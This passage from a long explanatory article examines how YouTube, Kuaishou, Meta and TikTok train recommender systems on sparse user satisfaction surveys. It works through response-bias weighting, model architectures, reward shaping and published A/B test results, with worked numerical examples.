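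L(θ) = Σ ℓ(s, ŝ(θ))

Here s is the answer a user gave, ŝ is the model's prediction, ℓ measures the error on one answer, and the sum covers all answered surveys.

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a model that predicts the probability that a user is satisfied. It counts four or five stars as satisfied and fewer as not satisfied, because user studies had shown that the ratings meant this. Predicting this probability also worked better in live experiments than predicting the number of stars.

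Most survey answers are high, so the model could learn to predict that every video is satisfying and still usually be right. To prevent this, the researchers counted each answer of one, two or three stars several times. Counting them three or five times gave the best results, and counting them many more times made the model less accurate.

This weighting makes the predicted chance of satisfaction too low, so it has to be corrected afterwards. Suppose that 80 of 100 similar answers are satisfied and each of the 20 unsatisfied ones counts five times. The model is then trained on 80 satisfied answers and the equivalent of 100 unsatisfied ones, so it predicts a 44% chance of satisfaction, or odds of 0.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by five corrects them to 4 to 1, which is the original 80%.

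### Correcting for who answers

The 80% still describes only the people who answered. Christakopoulou and colleagues found in 2020 that response rates rose with satisfaction. On their plot, the rate goes from roughly 1% where average scores were lowest to roughly 3.5% where they were highest. A model trained on these answers learns mostly from satisfied people, so its predictions may be too high for everyone else.

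Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by weighting each answer by one over the probability that the user would respond. In an invented example, a platform sends 1,000 surveys. Half go to keen users, who answer 10% of the time and are satisfied in 80% of cases. The other half go to casual users, who answer 2% of the time and are satisfied in 50% of cases.

| | Keen users | Casual users | Total |
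|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Answers | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Satisfied answers | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 | |
| Answers after weighting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied answers after weighting | 400 | 250 | 650 |

The raw share of satisfied answers is 45 out of 60, or 75%. After weighting, it is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%, which is the true figure for everyone surveyed.

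Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because ten people now represent 500. If one of them had answered differently, the estimate would have moved by five percentage points. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) rises from about 5 points to about 8. To limit this, the Google researchers capped the weights at the inverse of the 25th percentile of predicted response rates and set a lower limit at the inverse of the 75th. The cap brings back some of the bias. If each answer in the example could count at most 25 times, the estimate would be 525 out of 750, or 70%, halfway back to the raw figure.

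In practice nobody knows each user's probability of answering, so the platform has to predict that too. The 2020 paper does this with a network that has two outputs. One predicts satisfaction and learns only from answered surveys. The other predicts whether a user will answer and learns from all surveys, including those that users ignored. The training goal for satisfaction becomes

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(s, ŝ(θ)) / P(answer | user, video, context).

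Because 98% of surveys go unanswered, the researchers trained the response output on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then adjusted its predictions to match the true response rate. This was faster and more accurate than training on the raw data.

On past data, the weighted model predicted ratings better than the unweighted model for people who were unlikely to answer, and no worse for people who were likely to. In a live A/B test, it reduced unsatisfying engagement, mostly in groups with low response rates. In the group with the highest response rates, between 2.6% and 4.8%, unsatisfying engagement rose slightly. That fits the method, which gives relatively less weight to the most frequent respondents. The paper calls the overall reduction significant but doesn't give its size or explain how the platform identified unsatisfying engagement.

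Missing data can skew recommendations in other ways. In the September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, Beaupré said that when YouTube began using comments as a signal, his team took care not to treat disabled comments as a sign that nobody wanted to comment.

### What weighting cannot repair

The weights are right only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who answer are as satisfied on average as those who don't. In the example, the ten casual users who answered must be typical of all 500.

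Suppose half of the casual users are still satisfied, but satisfied ones answer 3% of the time and unsatisfied ones 1%. The platform still gets ten answers from casual users on average, but 7.5 come from satisfied users instead of five. The overall response rate for casual users is still 2%, so each of their answers still has a weight of 50. The weighted estimate is (400 + 375) / 1,000, or 77.5%, while the true figure is 65%. The raw share would have been 79%, so weighting barely helped. The platform has no way to notice the error, because the response rates and weights it sees are the same as before.

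This worry is realistic. The 2020 paper's causal diagram includes an unobserved factor that affects both whether a user answers and what the answer is, and the paper suggests that this factor is how much the user likes the item. Two viewers with the same history and the same phone can watch the same video on the same evening, and the one who loved it may be more willing to answer the survey. Better predictions of who will answer can't remove this difference unless the new inputs also reveal how much people liked the video.

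Weighting also can't account for people who never answer, because they have no answers to weight. If the model can distinguish them from other users, their probability of answering is zero and the formula divides by zero. If it can't, other users' answers stand in for theirs.

The researchers note that the ideal solution would be to make everyone answer. A platform can't do that, but it could pay a random sample of users enough that most of them respond, then compare their ratings with the weighted estimate. The paper reports no such check. Its tests show that weighting helped with the differences the model had data on, but not how much bias remains.

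### Testing on held-back answers

YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and monitors how closely its model's predictions match them. This shows whether the model has memorized its training data, a serious risk when a large network learns from few answers.

The reward-shaping paper scores its model by AUC. Take one satisfied and one unsatisfied answer at random, and the AUC is the probability that the model gave the satisfied one the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The paper compares models with different inputs:

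- Knowing which video the user watched was more informative than knowing how many seconds the user spent on it.
- Adding the time spent to the identity of the video and its creator brought a considerable improvement.
- Knowing only the user's history and context, and nothing about the video, worked as well as all three of those inputs together. Combining everything worked best.

The result for user history shows a weakness of this test. A recommender chooses between videos for one person at one moment, when the user's history is the same for every candidate. A model that uses only that history gives every candidate the same score, so it can't rank them, yet it can get a good AUC by separating generous raters from strict ones. Suppose half of users are satisfied with 90% of what they watch, the other half with 50%, and both groups answer equally often. A model that uses only each user's group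 has an AUC of 0.74. To test whether a model can rank videos, a platform should compare answers from the same person, but at a 2% response rate few people answer twice.

Held-back answers also come from the same respondents as the training data, so they have the same response bias. Testing on them won't reveal a model that overestimates how satisfied non-respondents are. The answers are also about videos the old recommender chose, and the new one will choose others. Google's teams often found that results on past data disagreed with live results, according to its 2019 paper on YouTube's ranking.

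### Adding predictions to the ranking score

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the list of suggestions beside or below a YouTube video. Earlier stages pick a few hundred candidates, and a single model then makes several predictions about each one. The paper divides these predictions into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. "Satisfaction" is a loose label for likes and dismissals, which are behaviour, but the live tests measured satisfaction with users' survey ratings.

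The system multiplies the predictions together to produce a ranking score, using weights that engineers tune by hand for the best results on both kinds of objective. Suppose the weights are exponents, and the model predicts 10 minutes of viewing and a 50% chance of satisfaction for one video, and 6 minutes and 90% for another. With both weights at 1, the scores are 5 and 5.4, so the second video ranks higher. If the weight on satisfaction drops to 0.5, the scores are 7.1 and 5.7, and the first video ranks higher. So even when the model predicts survey answers accurately, the effect on viewers depends on a weight that the company chooses and doesn't publish.

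#### Experts and gates

Usually, a model with several predictions shares its early layers between all of them. This saves computation, but it can do harm when the predictions have little in common, because a change that improves one may spoil another. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the shared network with several small networks called experts, which all receive the same input x. Each task k, such as predicting the rating, has its own gate, which decides how much each expert contributes:

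fₖ(x) = gₖ,₁(x) × f₁(x) + … + gₖ,ₙ(x) × fₙ(x)

On the right, f₁ to fₙ are the experts' outputs. The gate's weights g are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the input. A final layer for each task turns fₖ into a prediction. If the gate for watch time puts 70% of its weight on expert 1 and the gate for ratings puts 70% on expert 3, training on watch time will mostly change expert 1, so expert 3 can specialize in ratings.

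Some engagement tasks shared several experts with one another, while the satisfaction tasks tended to rely on a small subset of the experts. This suggests that predicting satisfaction required somewhat different information from predicting engagement, although it doesn't show how different.

The gates also collapsed about 20% of the time, giving most experts almost no weight. The team solved this by randomly switching off experts with a 10% probability during training.

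Three live experiments compared larger or redesigned models with a small model that shared its layers:

| Model | Multiplications | Time spent on recommended videos | Metric based on survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

These are rare public figures on the correlation across changes described in the first section. All three changes raised both watch time and survey ratings, but the larger shared model raised survey ratings more than the four-expert model did and watch time less.

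These changes made the model better at predicting both watch time and satisfaction, and a better model can find more videos that a viewer will both watch for a long time and rate highly. A change that gave watch time more weight or added autoplay could well have a different effect, so the results don't show that whatever raises watch time on YouTube also raises satisfaction. The paper calls the improvements from experts significant but gives no margins of error or number of users.

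#### Removing the effect of position

People tend to click whatever is at the top of a list. A model that learns from clicks will therefore overrate videos that the old system placed there, and the next system will repeat its choices. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small side network that receives the position and the type of device. During training,

log-odds of a click = appeal of the video to this user + effect of position.

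Suppose a video's appeal is −2 and the top position adds 1. The model predicts that 27% of viewers will click the video at the top and 12% will click it in a position that adds nothing. Position accounts for the difference, so the estimate of the video's appeal doesn't have to change. When the system ranks new candidates, it leaves position out and ranks them by appeal alone.

The side network increased the engagement metric by 0.24%. Giving the main model the position as another input reduced it by 0.07%, and a more elaborate method that trained the model to ignore position increased it by 0.01%. The paper reports only engagement for these experiments, so we can't tell whether viewers were also more satisfied.

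### Rewarding a recommender for satisfied viewing

A recommender can also use predicted satisfaction earlier, when it learns which videos to propose. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues first presented this approach in a 2021 workshop paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, and the 2025 version reports the same experiment.

The paper opens by comparing what people do with what they say across more than two million surveyed interactions. It measures behaviour by the completion ratio, the share of an item's length that the user played. Items with more stars had a higher median completion ratio, but the ratios varied widely among items with the same number of stars. This is the closest these papers come to the missing correlation between watch time and survey answers, but the text gives no coefficient. The comparison also pools different people and items, so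 part of the pattern could come from people who both finish more videos and give higher ratings.

The recommender in the paper uses reinforcement learning. It assigns each video a probability of being its next choice, given the user's history. After the user responds, the system receives a reward, and training makes choices with high rewards more likely. If the reward is watch time alone, the recommender learns to maximize watch time. The researchers changed it to

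reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction.

An additional output on the recommender's own network learns from survey answers to predict satisfaction. The recommender trains on engagement alone at first, and its reward includes predicted satisfaction only after this output has had time to learn. The training data come from choices that older systems made, so the method multiplies each update by π/β, where π is the new recommender's probability of choosing the video and β is the older system's. This is inverse propensity weighting again, but here it corrects for which videos users saw instead of which surveys they answered.

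Multiplying engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter rule did both by also setting the reward to zero unless that probability was above 0.75. Suppose a user watches one video for 12 minutes with a predicted satisfaction of 0.7 and another for 9 minutes with 0.8. Multiplication alone gives rewards of 8.4 and 7.2, so the longer viewing gets the higher reward. The stricter rule gives 0 and 7.2.

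The A/B test ran for over a month on a fixed set of randomly chosen users. The control group had the same kind of recommender, but its reward was based only on engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement, using predicted answers | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement, using predicted answers | −0.93% |
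| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The effects are small, but the change affected only one of several systems that propose videos, and a separate ranking model still made the final selection. The survey answers improved, but they are the only results in the table not reported as significant.

The paper doesn't report the change in total engagement, so it's unclear whether engagement and satisfaction moved together in this experiment. If satisfied and unsatisfying engagement make up the total, the 0.23% gain in satisfied engagement and the 0.93% loss in unsatisfying engagement cancel out when satisfied engagement is 80% of the total. If its share was higher, total engagement rose. If its share was lower, total engagement fell while satisfaction improved.

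### What is known of later practice

These papers describe systems from around 2019 to 2021, and YouTube has changed its ranking since. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Learned Ranking Function* that YouTube replaced its earlier ranking formula, which had weights tuned by an automatic search, with a small network that learns how to combine the predictions. The network launched on the page where people watch videos, and later on the home page and Shorts. Its main goal is "user satisfaction on watches", added up over time. The paper refers to earlier work for the definition of this metric, which is probably the satisfied engagement of the reward-shaping paper or something close to it.

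The network scores a candidate by

P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift,

where P(leave) is the probability that the user gives up on the list when looking at this video. Lift is the future satisfaction expected if the user clicks, minus the future satisfaction expected if the user leaves. The subtraction matters because someone who leaves one list may find something good on another page. If a user can expect 10 units of future satisfaction after clicking a video and 8 after leaving, the video gets credit for 2.

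Ranking with a simplified version of this score raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Accounting for users who leave added 0.66% (interval 0.60% to 0.72%). The system also occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list, which produces data on videos it would have ranked lower. This helps with the extrapolation problem, at least among videos that reach the final stage.

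### When predicted satisfaction is mostly engagement

If a survey prediction model relies mainly on watch time, its predictions will rise whenever watch time does, regardless of what users would have said. A company could then report that engagement and predicted satisfaction moved together, but this would be very little evidence that engagement tracked the satisfaction users would have reported.

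The autoplay example from the first section shows how this happens. Before autoplay, the three videos had watch times of 2, 6 and 10 minutes and ratings of 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2 stars. A model that uses only watch time can fit these ratings perfectly:

predicted rating = 2.7 + 0.15 × minutes.

Autoplay then adds two minutes to each video. The model predicts 3.3, 3.9 and 4.5 stars, which raises the predicted average from 3.6 to 3.9, but the users' real average falls to 3.3. Valued watch time based on the predictions rises from 10 minutes to 12, while the figure based on real ratings falls to zero.

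Only answers that users give after autoplay starts can reveal the problem. The model makes no errors on ratings held back from before the change, so those ratings show only that it learned the old relationship. New surveys in both groups of an A/B test show whether that relationship still holds.

Google's models are less extreme than this one. In the reward-shaping paper, the identity of a video predicted ratings better than the time spent on it, so a model can learn that people watch a certain video to the end and then rate it poorly. Time spent still made a considerable difference, and engagement also affects the predictions indirectly. The satisfaction output uses descriptions of users and videos from the part of the network that learns to recommend, and the researchers blocked the output from altering those descriptions. If two videos get similar engagement but differ in how satisfied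 they leave viewers, training may have done little to give them different descriptions.

The problem is more serious when a company also uses predictions to judge the outcome. Because survey answers were so scarce, the reward-shaping experiment's main metric was based on predicted answers, which the paper in places calls "ground truth". These predictions came from a separate model with a considerably different design and different inputs, which makes it less likely that the recommender simply exploited its own errors. But if both models learned from the same kind of survey, with the same people not answering, they could share some mistakes. The researchers suspected that predicting a yes or a no had worked better partly because they had trained the metric's model the same way.

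The real survey answers in that experiment are therefore better evidence than the more numerous predicted ones. Likes, dislikes and dismissals also help, since the satisfaction model didn't use them as inputs. *Learned Ranking Function* reports tight confidence intervals, but they cover only chance variation in the metric. If the metric is a prediction, the intervals don't account for errors in predicting what users would say.

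*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a paper on short-video ranking, compares behaviour and answers more directly. It ranks videos once by the average of several predictions of user behaviour and once by questionnaire answers, and treats disagreement between the two rankings as bias. A platform can make this comparison only for videos users have rated, so it still needs a steady supply of new answers.

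The number of answers a platform needs depends on the size of the loss it wants to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, about 175 answers per group give an 80% chance of detecting autoplay's drop of 0.3 stars. At a 2% response rate, the platform would have to show nearly 9,000 surveys per group, which is easy for a large service. To detect the shift of 0.01 standard deviations considered in the first section, it would have to show almost eight million per group. Platforms can use fresh surveys to detect a badly broken prediction model quickly, but the surveys are much less useful for the small changes that platforms test every day, where companies rely on predictions the most.

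## What happened when Meta, Kuaishou and TikTok ranked videos by predicted survey answers?

Google's reward-shaping paper left open whether total engagement rose or fell when a recommender was optimized for satisfied viewing. Short-video companies have since published tests that partly answer this. At Kuaishou, a Chinese app, using survey answers in ranking raised watch time by about 0.5% and satisfied answers by 0.5% to 0.9%. On Facebook Reels, Meta reported increases of more than 5% in both engagement and high survey ratings. Another Meta test and one at TikTok reduced complaints about videos, but the published results of these two tests don't include a figure for stated satisfaction. The companies seem to disagree about how closely survey answers follow behaviour, since Kuaishou's engineers describe a strong correlation and Meta's researchers describe the two as nearly independent.

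### The questions and who answered them

Of the three companies' survey questions, Kuaishou's comes closest to measuring stated satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small panel at the bottom of the playing video that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The panel appears on about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the panels, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. The engineers wanted answers from people who had seen enough to judge, so the panel appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. As a result, nobody rates a video they swipe away at once.

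*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a paper by TikTok engineers, describes two surveys that TikTok runs in its main feed. One asks whether users liked a video they recently watched, and they can answer "I like it", "I don't like it" or a neutral option. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as sexual, hateful or spammy content. The paper doesn't report how many responses either survey received.

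Meta has tried asking users how well videos match their interests instead of how satisfied they are. In January 2026, it described a model for Facebook Reels that learns from answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The company collects thousands of these answers a day. Its research suggested that a match depends on a video's sound, production style and mood as well as its topic.

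A question about the future is further still from satisfaction. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, asked users how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this". They compared this question with two others:

| Short name | What users rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to return | How likely they were to come back for more posts like this | 63,708 |
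| Interest match | To what extent the video matched their interests | 58,872 |
| Worth your time | Whether the video was worth their time | 76,263 |

The roughly 199,000 answers came from 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. A survey could appear after any video, including one the user had skipped, so these data include the quick rejections that Kuaishou's data miss. The researchers also interviewed eight people to check how they understood the new question, and seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions.

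### How closely the answers followed behaviour

On Kuaishou, people engaged significantly less than their own average with videos they said they were dissatisfied with, and more than their average with videos they said they were satisfied with. Li and colleagues call this a strong correlation but give no coefficient in the text. Because they compared each user with that user's own average, the pattern can't come from heavy viewers also being easy to please.

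Under the seven-second rule, users had watched every surveyed video for at least seven seconds or half its length, whereas their averages across all videos include the ones they swiped away. Surveyed videos would therefore tend to have above-average watch time even if people answered at random. This makes the high engagement of satisfied users weaker evidence that engagement tracks satisfaction, but the low engagement of dissatisfied users is stronger evidence because it fell below average despite the rule.

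Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. They found values below 0.15 between intent to return and each kind of engagement, which they took to show substantial independence.

#### What a mutual information of 0.15 allows

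A value of 0.15 sounds close to zero, but mutual information isn't on the same scale as a correlation. For two variables that together follow a normal distribution,

mutual information = −½ × ln(1 − r²).

This formula gives the result in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Setting it to 0.15 and solving for r gives

r² = 1 − e^(−0.30) = 0.26, so r = 0.51.

The paper doesn't state its unit, but 0.15 bits would correspond to an r of about 0.43. The calculation is only an illustration, because neither five-point answers nor likes follow a normal distribution. Also, 0.15 is an upper limit, so the real links may be much weaker, though it doesn't rule out a correlation that psychologists would usually call large.

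The limit is even less informative for rare actions. If users like 2% of videos, there is so little uncertainty about likes that their mutual information with anything else can't exceed 0.10 nats (0.14 bits). The value would therefore be below 0.15 even if survey answers predicted every like perfectly.

Kuaishou's strong correlation and Meta's near-independence may therefore be relationships of similar strength. Suppose 80% of answers are "satisfied", and people watch the videos that satisfy them for half a standard deviation longer than the others. A chart of the two average watch times would show a clear gap, and with enough answers the gap would be highly statistically significant. Yet the correlation between watch time and the answer would be only about 0.2, which the formula converts to 0.02 nats. Averages over many views can differ reliably even when the watch time of a single view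 is a poor predictor of that viewer's answer.

The questions also differ, so the links may not be equally strong. Someone can be satisfied with a clip without planning to come back for more like it. Meta's researchers later softened their claim. In their October preprint, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote that the survey's information "cannot be inferred from observed engagement alone". The conference version says that engagement doesn't fully capture it, which fits a moderate correlation much better.

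#### How well Meta had guessed people's interests

Before building its new model, Meta used unpublished rules of thumb to infer Facebook Reels users' interests. When these rules classed a video as a match for a user's interests, the user agreed in the survey 48.3% of the time (the rules' precision). The rules found 45.4% of the true matches (their recall) and classed 59.5% of all videos correctly (their accuracy). The new model has a precision of 63.2%, a recall of 66.1% and an accuracy of 71.5%.

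Precision is hard to judge without knowing how common true matches are, and Meta doesn't say. But its other figures imply the answer. If a share m of the videos are true matches,

accuracy = 1 − m + recall × m × (2 − 1/precision).

The share of videos that were matches, m, comes to about 39% whether it is calculated from the old rules' figures or the new model's. Random guesses would therefore have had a precision of 39%. The old rules' precision was nine percentage points higher than that, and the new model's was 24 points higher. Classing every video as a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules were.

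Meta had been quite bad at guessing which videos matched people's interests, at least judging by their survey answers. This result doesn't show how precise watch time was, since the rules may have relied on topics or other clues. But it suggests that a company with plenty of behavioural data can still misjudge what people would say about a video, and that training on their answers helps.

### Which answers predicted whether people came back

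If platforms rank by survey answers to keep users, those answers should help predict who returns. Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether they predict who returns the next day. They counted users as having returned if they watched more recommended videos that day than the least active 5% of active users typically do. This threshold excludes people who opened the app by accident.

Their baseline model predicted whether a user would return, based on the user's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, what the user did with the surveyed video, the video's topic and creator, and details such as age group. They then added one survey answer to the model and checked whether this improved its predictions on data held back from training.

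| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| With intent to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| With worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Users' stated intent to return improved predictions of whether they would watch again the next day. Their answers about interests and about whether a video was worth their time did not improve the predictions significantly, even though "worth your time" is the closest of these questions to satisfaction.

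The three kinds of answer are related. In users' average answers within a category of videos, intent to return correlated with worth your time at 0.63 and with interest match at 0.58. For videos on subjects such as motivation, learning and DIY, intent to return correlated more strongly with worth your time (0.69) than with interest match (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interest match (0.65) than with worth your time (0.51).

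Averages usually correlate more strongly than single answers because averaging removes some of the noise. Part of the correlation could also come from people who give high answers to everything. The correlations seem to rest on far less data than the total of 199,000 answers suggests. Meta ran the surveys separately, and the published margins of error imply only a few thousand pairs of averages. The preprint gave a margin of 0.71 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.63, an error that the conference version corrects.

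Although the questions overlap heavily, answers to only one predicted whether users returned, probably because it asked them to forecast that outcome. A user may know about a long flight tomorrow or plan to delete the app, and neither appears in the activity data. Such knowledge affects an answer about returning much more than one about whether a cooking video was worth watching. The question about returning mentions "posts like this", but people may answer partly for the app as a whole.

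The failure of "worth your time" has several possible explanations too. The baseline already included data on whether the user had watched, liked or skipped the video, so the answer may have been informative but redundant. One video is also a small part of what most people watch in a day, so its quality may hardly affect whether they come back. Or people may return for reasons that have little to do with satisfaction, and *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives among them. A habitual user can correctly answer that they're very likely to return without having enjoyed the videos.

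The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Item-level satisfaction added no detectable information about return over one day, but this doesn't show that satisfaction has no effect on retention over months. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop had said that some surveys predict retention and others don't. Meta's result is public evidence for this, though over a much shorter period.

The improvement is also large enough to call for some caution. One answer about one video eliminated nearly a quarter of the errors left by a model with 28 days of history, cutting the share of wrong predictions from 22% to 17%. Different people answered each survey, so each question needs a baseline calculated on its own respondents. The paper describes paired comparisons but reports a single baseline for all three questions, so readers can't check how much the groups differed to begin with.

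The effect is more plausible for people with little history, because a model knows less about them. For these people, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by an average of 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. Among all users, answering "unlikely" lowered it by 2.1 points.

TikTok's engineers define the survey like rate as the share of submitted answers that say "I like it". Yu and colleagues, who are among those engineers, write that in their experience this rate correlates strongly with the number of people who use TikTok each day. A correlation across A/B tests would be excellent evidence that satisfying users keeps them on the app, but they give no coefficient and don't say whether they compared tests, countries or months.

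We would learn very little from comparing months, because any two figures that grow over the same period correlate. If the like rate rose from 60% to 61% to 62% over three years while daily users grew from 100 million to 110 million to 120 million, the correlation would be 1 even if advertising had brought in all the new users.

### How Kuaishou trains on so few answers

Kuaishou continuously updates its ranking model with new data, nearly all of it about behaviour such as clicks and watch times. Fewer than one in 10,000 views would come with a survey answer, so adding the answers to this data would have almost no effect on the model. Giving each answer a very large weight could let a handful of them disrupt the ranking for everyone. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey answers their own parameters.

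The main model turns a description x of the user and the video into an internal representation by multiplying it by a large matrix, W. The engineers added a small module beside it, which multiplies x by two thin matrices, A and then B:

main representation = W × x
survey representation = B × A × x

Developers often use this technique, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, to adjust large language models with less computation. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, together they contain 16,000, which is a more realistic number to learn from sparse survey answers.

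The system adds the two representations and passes the sum to two networks. One predicts which videos users prefer, as measured by their behaviour, and the other predicts which videos they would call satisfying. Each network combines several expert subnetworks, as YouTube's ranking model does. During training, behavioural data updates only W and the behaviour network, while survey answers update only A, B and the satisfaction network. The behaviour network can therefore use what the survey module has learned without the large volume of behavioural data overwriting it.

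The satisfaction network learns from pairs of videos in which one got a better answer than the other. If it gives them scores s₁ and s₂, the error for that pair is

−ln σ(s₁ − s₂),

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The error is 0.69 when both scores are equal and 0.13 when the better-rated video leads by 2. Training on pairs suits ranking, which only needs to get the order right.

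Up to this point, the answers affect the main ranking only through the survey representation. A further training goal applies them directly. It adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. For each pair of videos,

error = −ln σ(0.1 × [ln(m₁/m₂) − ln(s₁/s₂)]).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the main model's scores for the same two videos. The error falls as the main model's preference for the better-rated video grows relative to the satisfaction network's. If the satisfaction network scores the videos 0.6 and 0.4 and the main model scores both 0.5, the bracket is −0.41. If training then moves the main model's scores to 0.7 and 0.3, the bracket rises to +0.44 and the error falls.

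The usual version of the method uses a frozen copy of an older model for comparison. Kuaishou uses the satisfaction network instead because it keeps learning from new answers, so the comparison stays current as tastes change.

This last step does change W, so answers and behaviour aren't fully separated. The engineers found that giving the step more weight improved results up to a point and then made them worse, which they attribute to behaviour counting for too little. The app orders videos using only the main model's score.

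On past survey data from two unnamed parts of the app, the full system ranked satisfying videos somewhat better than competing methods. Its hit ratio for the top position was 0.477 in one part and 0.511 in the other, compared with 0.469 and 0.481 for SAQRec, an earlier method that fills in missing answers. Removing the small survey module hurt the results more than any other change the engineers tried.

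### How Meta and TikTok use the predictions

Meta's Reels model is simpler. The main Reels ranking model already predicts many kinds of behaviour. Meta trained a lightweight additional layer that uses those predictions and some new data on users and videos to estimate whether a user would report that a video was a good match. The ranking formula modestly boosts videos with high estimates and demotes those with low ones. Meta also uses the estimates earlier in the recommendation process, to revise its profile of each user's interests and to train the models that collect candidate videos.

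With these inputs, the estimates could mostly reflect predicted engagement. The layer can still help by combining the behaviour predictions in new ways. It could learn, for example, that a long predicted watch is a bad sign when a "not interested" tap is also likely.

The survey estimates also appear to be a small part of the system. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a page for users updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions used in the ranking, including how long a user will watch a reel and whether they will like or hide it. All ten are predictions of behaviour rather than survey answers. Meta describes the list as partial, so the survey model may well still be in use.

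The system that predicts intent to return works in a similar way, and the paper gives its rule. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They dropped neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate. Its estimate p then changes a video's ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount.
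- If p is below 0.38, the score falls in proportion to how far p lies below 0.38.
- If p is anywhere in between, the score stays the same.

With a hypothetical penalty factor of 0.5, a video with a p of 0.2 loses 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 points, and one with a p of 0.3 loses 0.04. The researchers set the upper threshold so that users' answers would justify 80% of boosts. They aimed for only 60% for demotions, so up to 40% of demoted videos could be ones the user would have wanted more of.

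This model also relies heavily on predicted behaviour. Those inputs would be of little use if intent to return were independent of engagement, so using them means assuming that the two are connected.

TikTok focuses on avoiding bad experiences. Its model predicts the probability of each negative survey answer, such as "I don't like it" or "sexual", and the ranking score is a weighted sum of these probabilities and the usual predictions of likes, shares and follows. TikTok shows the user the 8 to 10 videos with the highest scores. Yu and colleagues don't publish the weights.

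TikTok's engineers also wanted to test whether the model could rank videos for one person, but hardly anyone answers enough surveys for that. Instead, they tested whether it could pick out the videos each person had liked, shared or saved. On this test, the AUC for the satisfaction survey rose from 0.700 to 0.717 after they improved the model and corrected for response bias. The test is practical, but it scores the model on how well it predicts engagement, even though the model is supposed to correct for the shortcomings of engagement. A model would score lower for correctly predicting that someone would regret a video they had liked.

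### What the A/B tests found

| | Kuaishou | Facebook Reels interest model | Meta intent to return | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 7 days | Not published | 14 days | Not published |
| Engagement | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | Total engagement +5.2% | Likes +0.17%, skips −0.19% | Dislikes −2.57% |
| Retention | +0.04% in both | "Improved" | Sessions per user +0.03% | +0.01% |
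| Favorable answers | +0.93% and +0.53% | +5.4% | Not published | Not published |
| Unfavorable answers | −0.65% and −1.13% | −6.84% | Not published | "Inappropriate" −2.06% |

Kuaishou's test is the most informative about whether engagement and satisfaction moved together. It ran on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the app. In both, watch time, likes, comments and satisfied survey answers rose, while dissatisfied answers fell. Li and colleagues call the gains statistically significant but publish no margins of error.

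They also don't say how many people answered the survey during the test, which matters because answers are rare. If 70% of answers are normally positive, a test needs about 78,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.93%. At less than one answer per 10,000 views, that takes at least 780 million views per group. A very large app can reach this number in a week, so the result is plausible, but readers can't check whether the test had enough answers.

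The number of videos watched rose more than total watch time did, by 0.63% in one part of the app and 0.84% in the other. The average time per video therefore fell slightly, by about 0.07% and 0.38%. Total watch time and satisfied answers both rose in this test, but a team that judged the change by average time per video would have recorded a small loss.

Meta's gains on Facebook Reels are about ten times as large. The company says that more than 10 million users took part, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But Meta doesn't define total engagement, and a 5.2% rise in a sum of likes, comments and shares would mean something different from a 5.2% rise in viewing. Meta also describes several uses of the survey model without saying which ones the test covered. It doesn't report the length of the test or a margin of error, so the direction of these results is more credible than their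 size.

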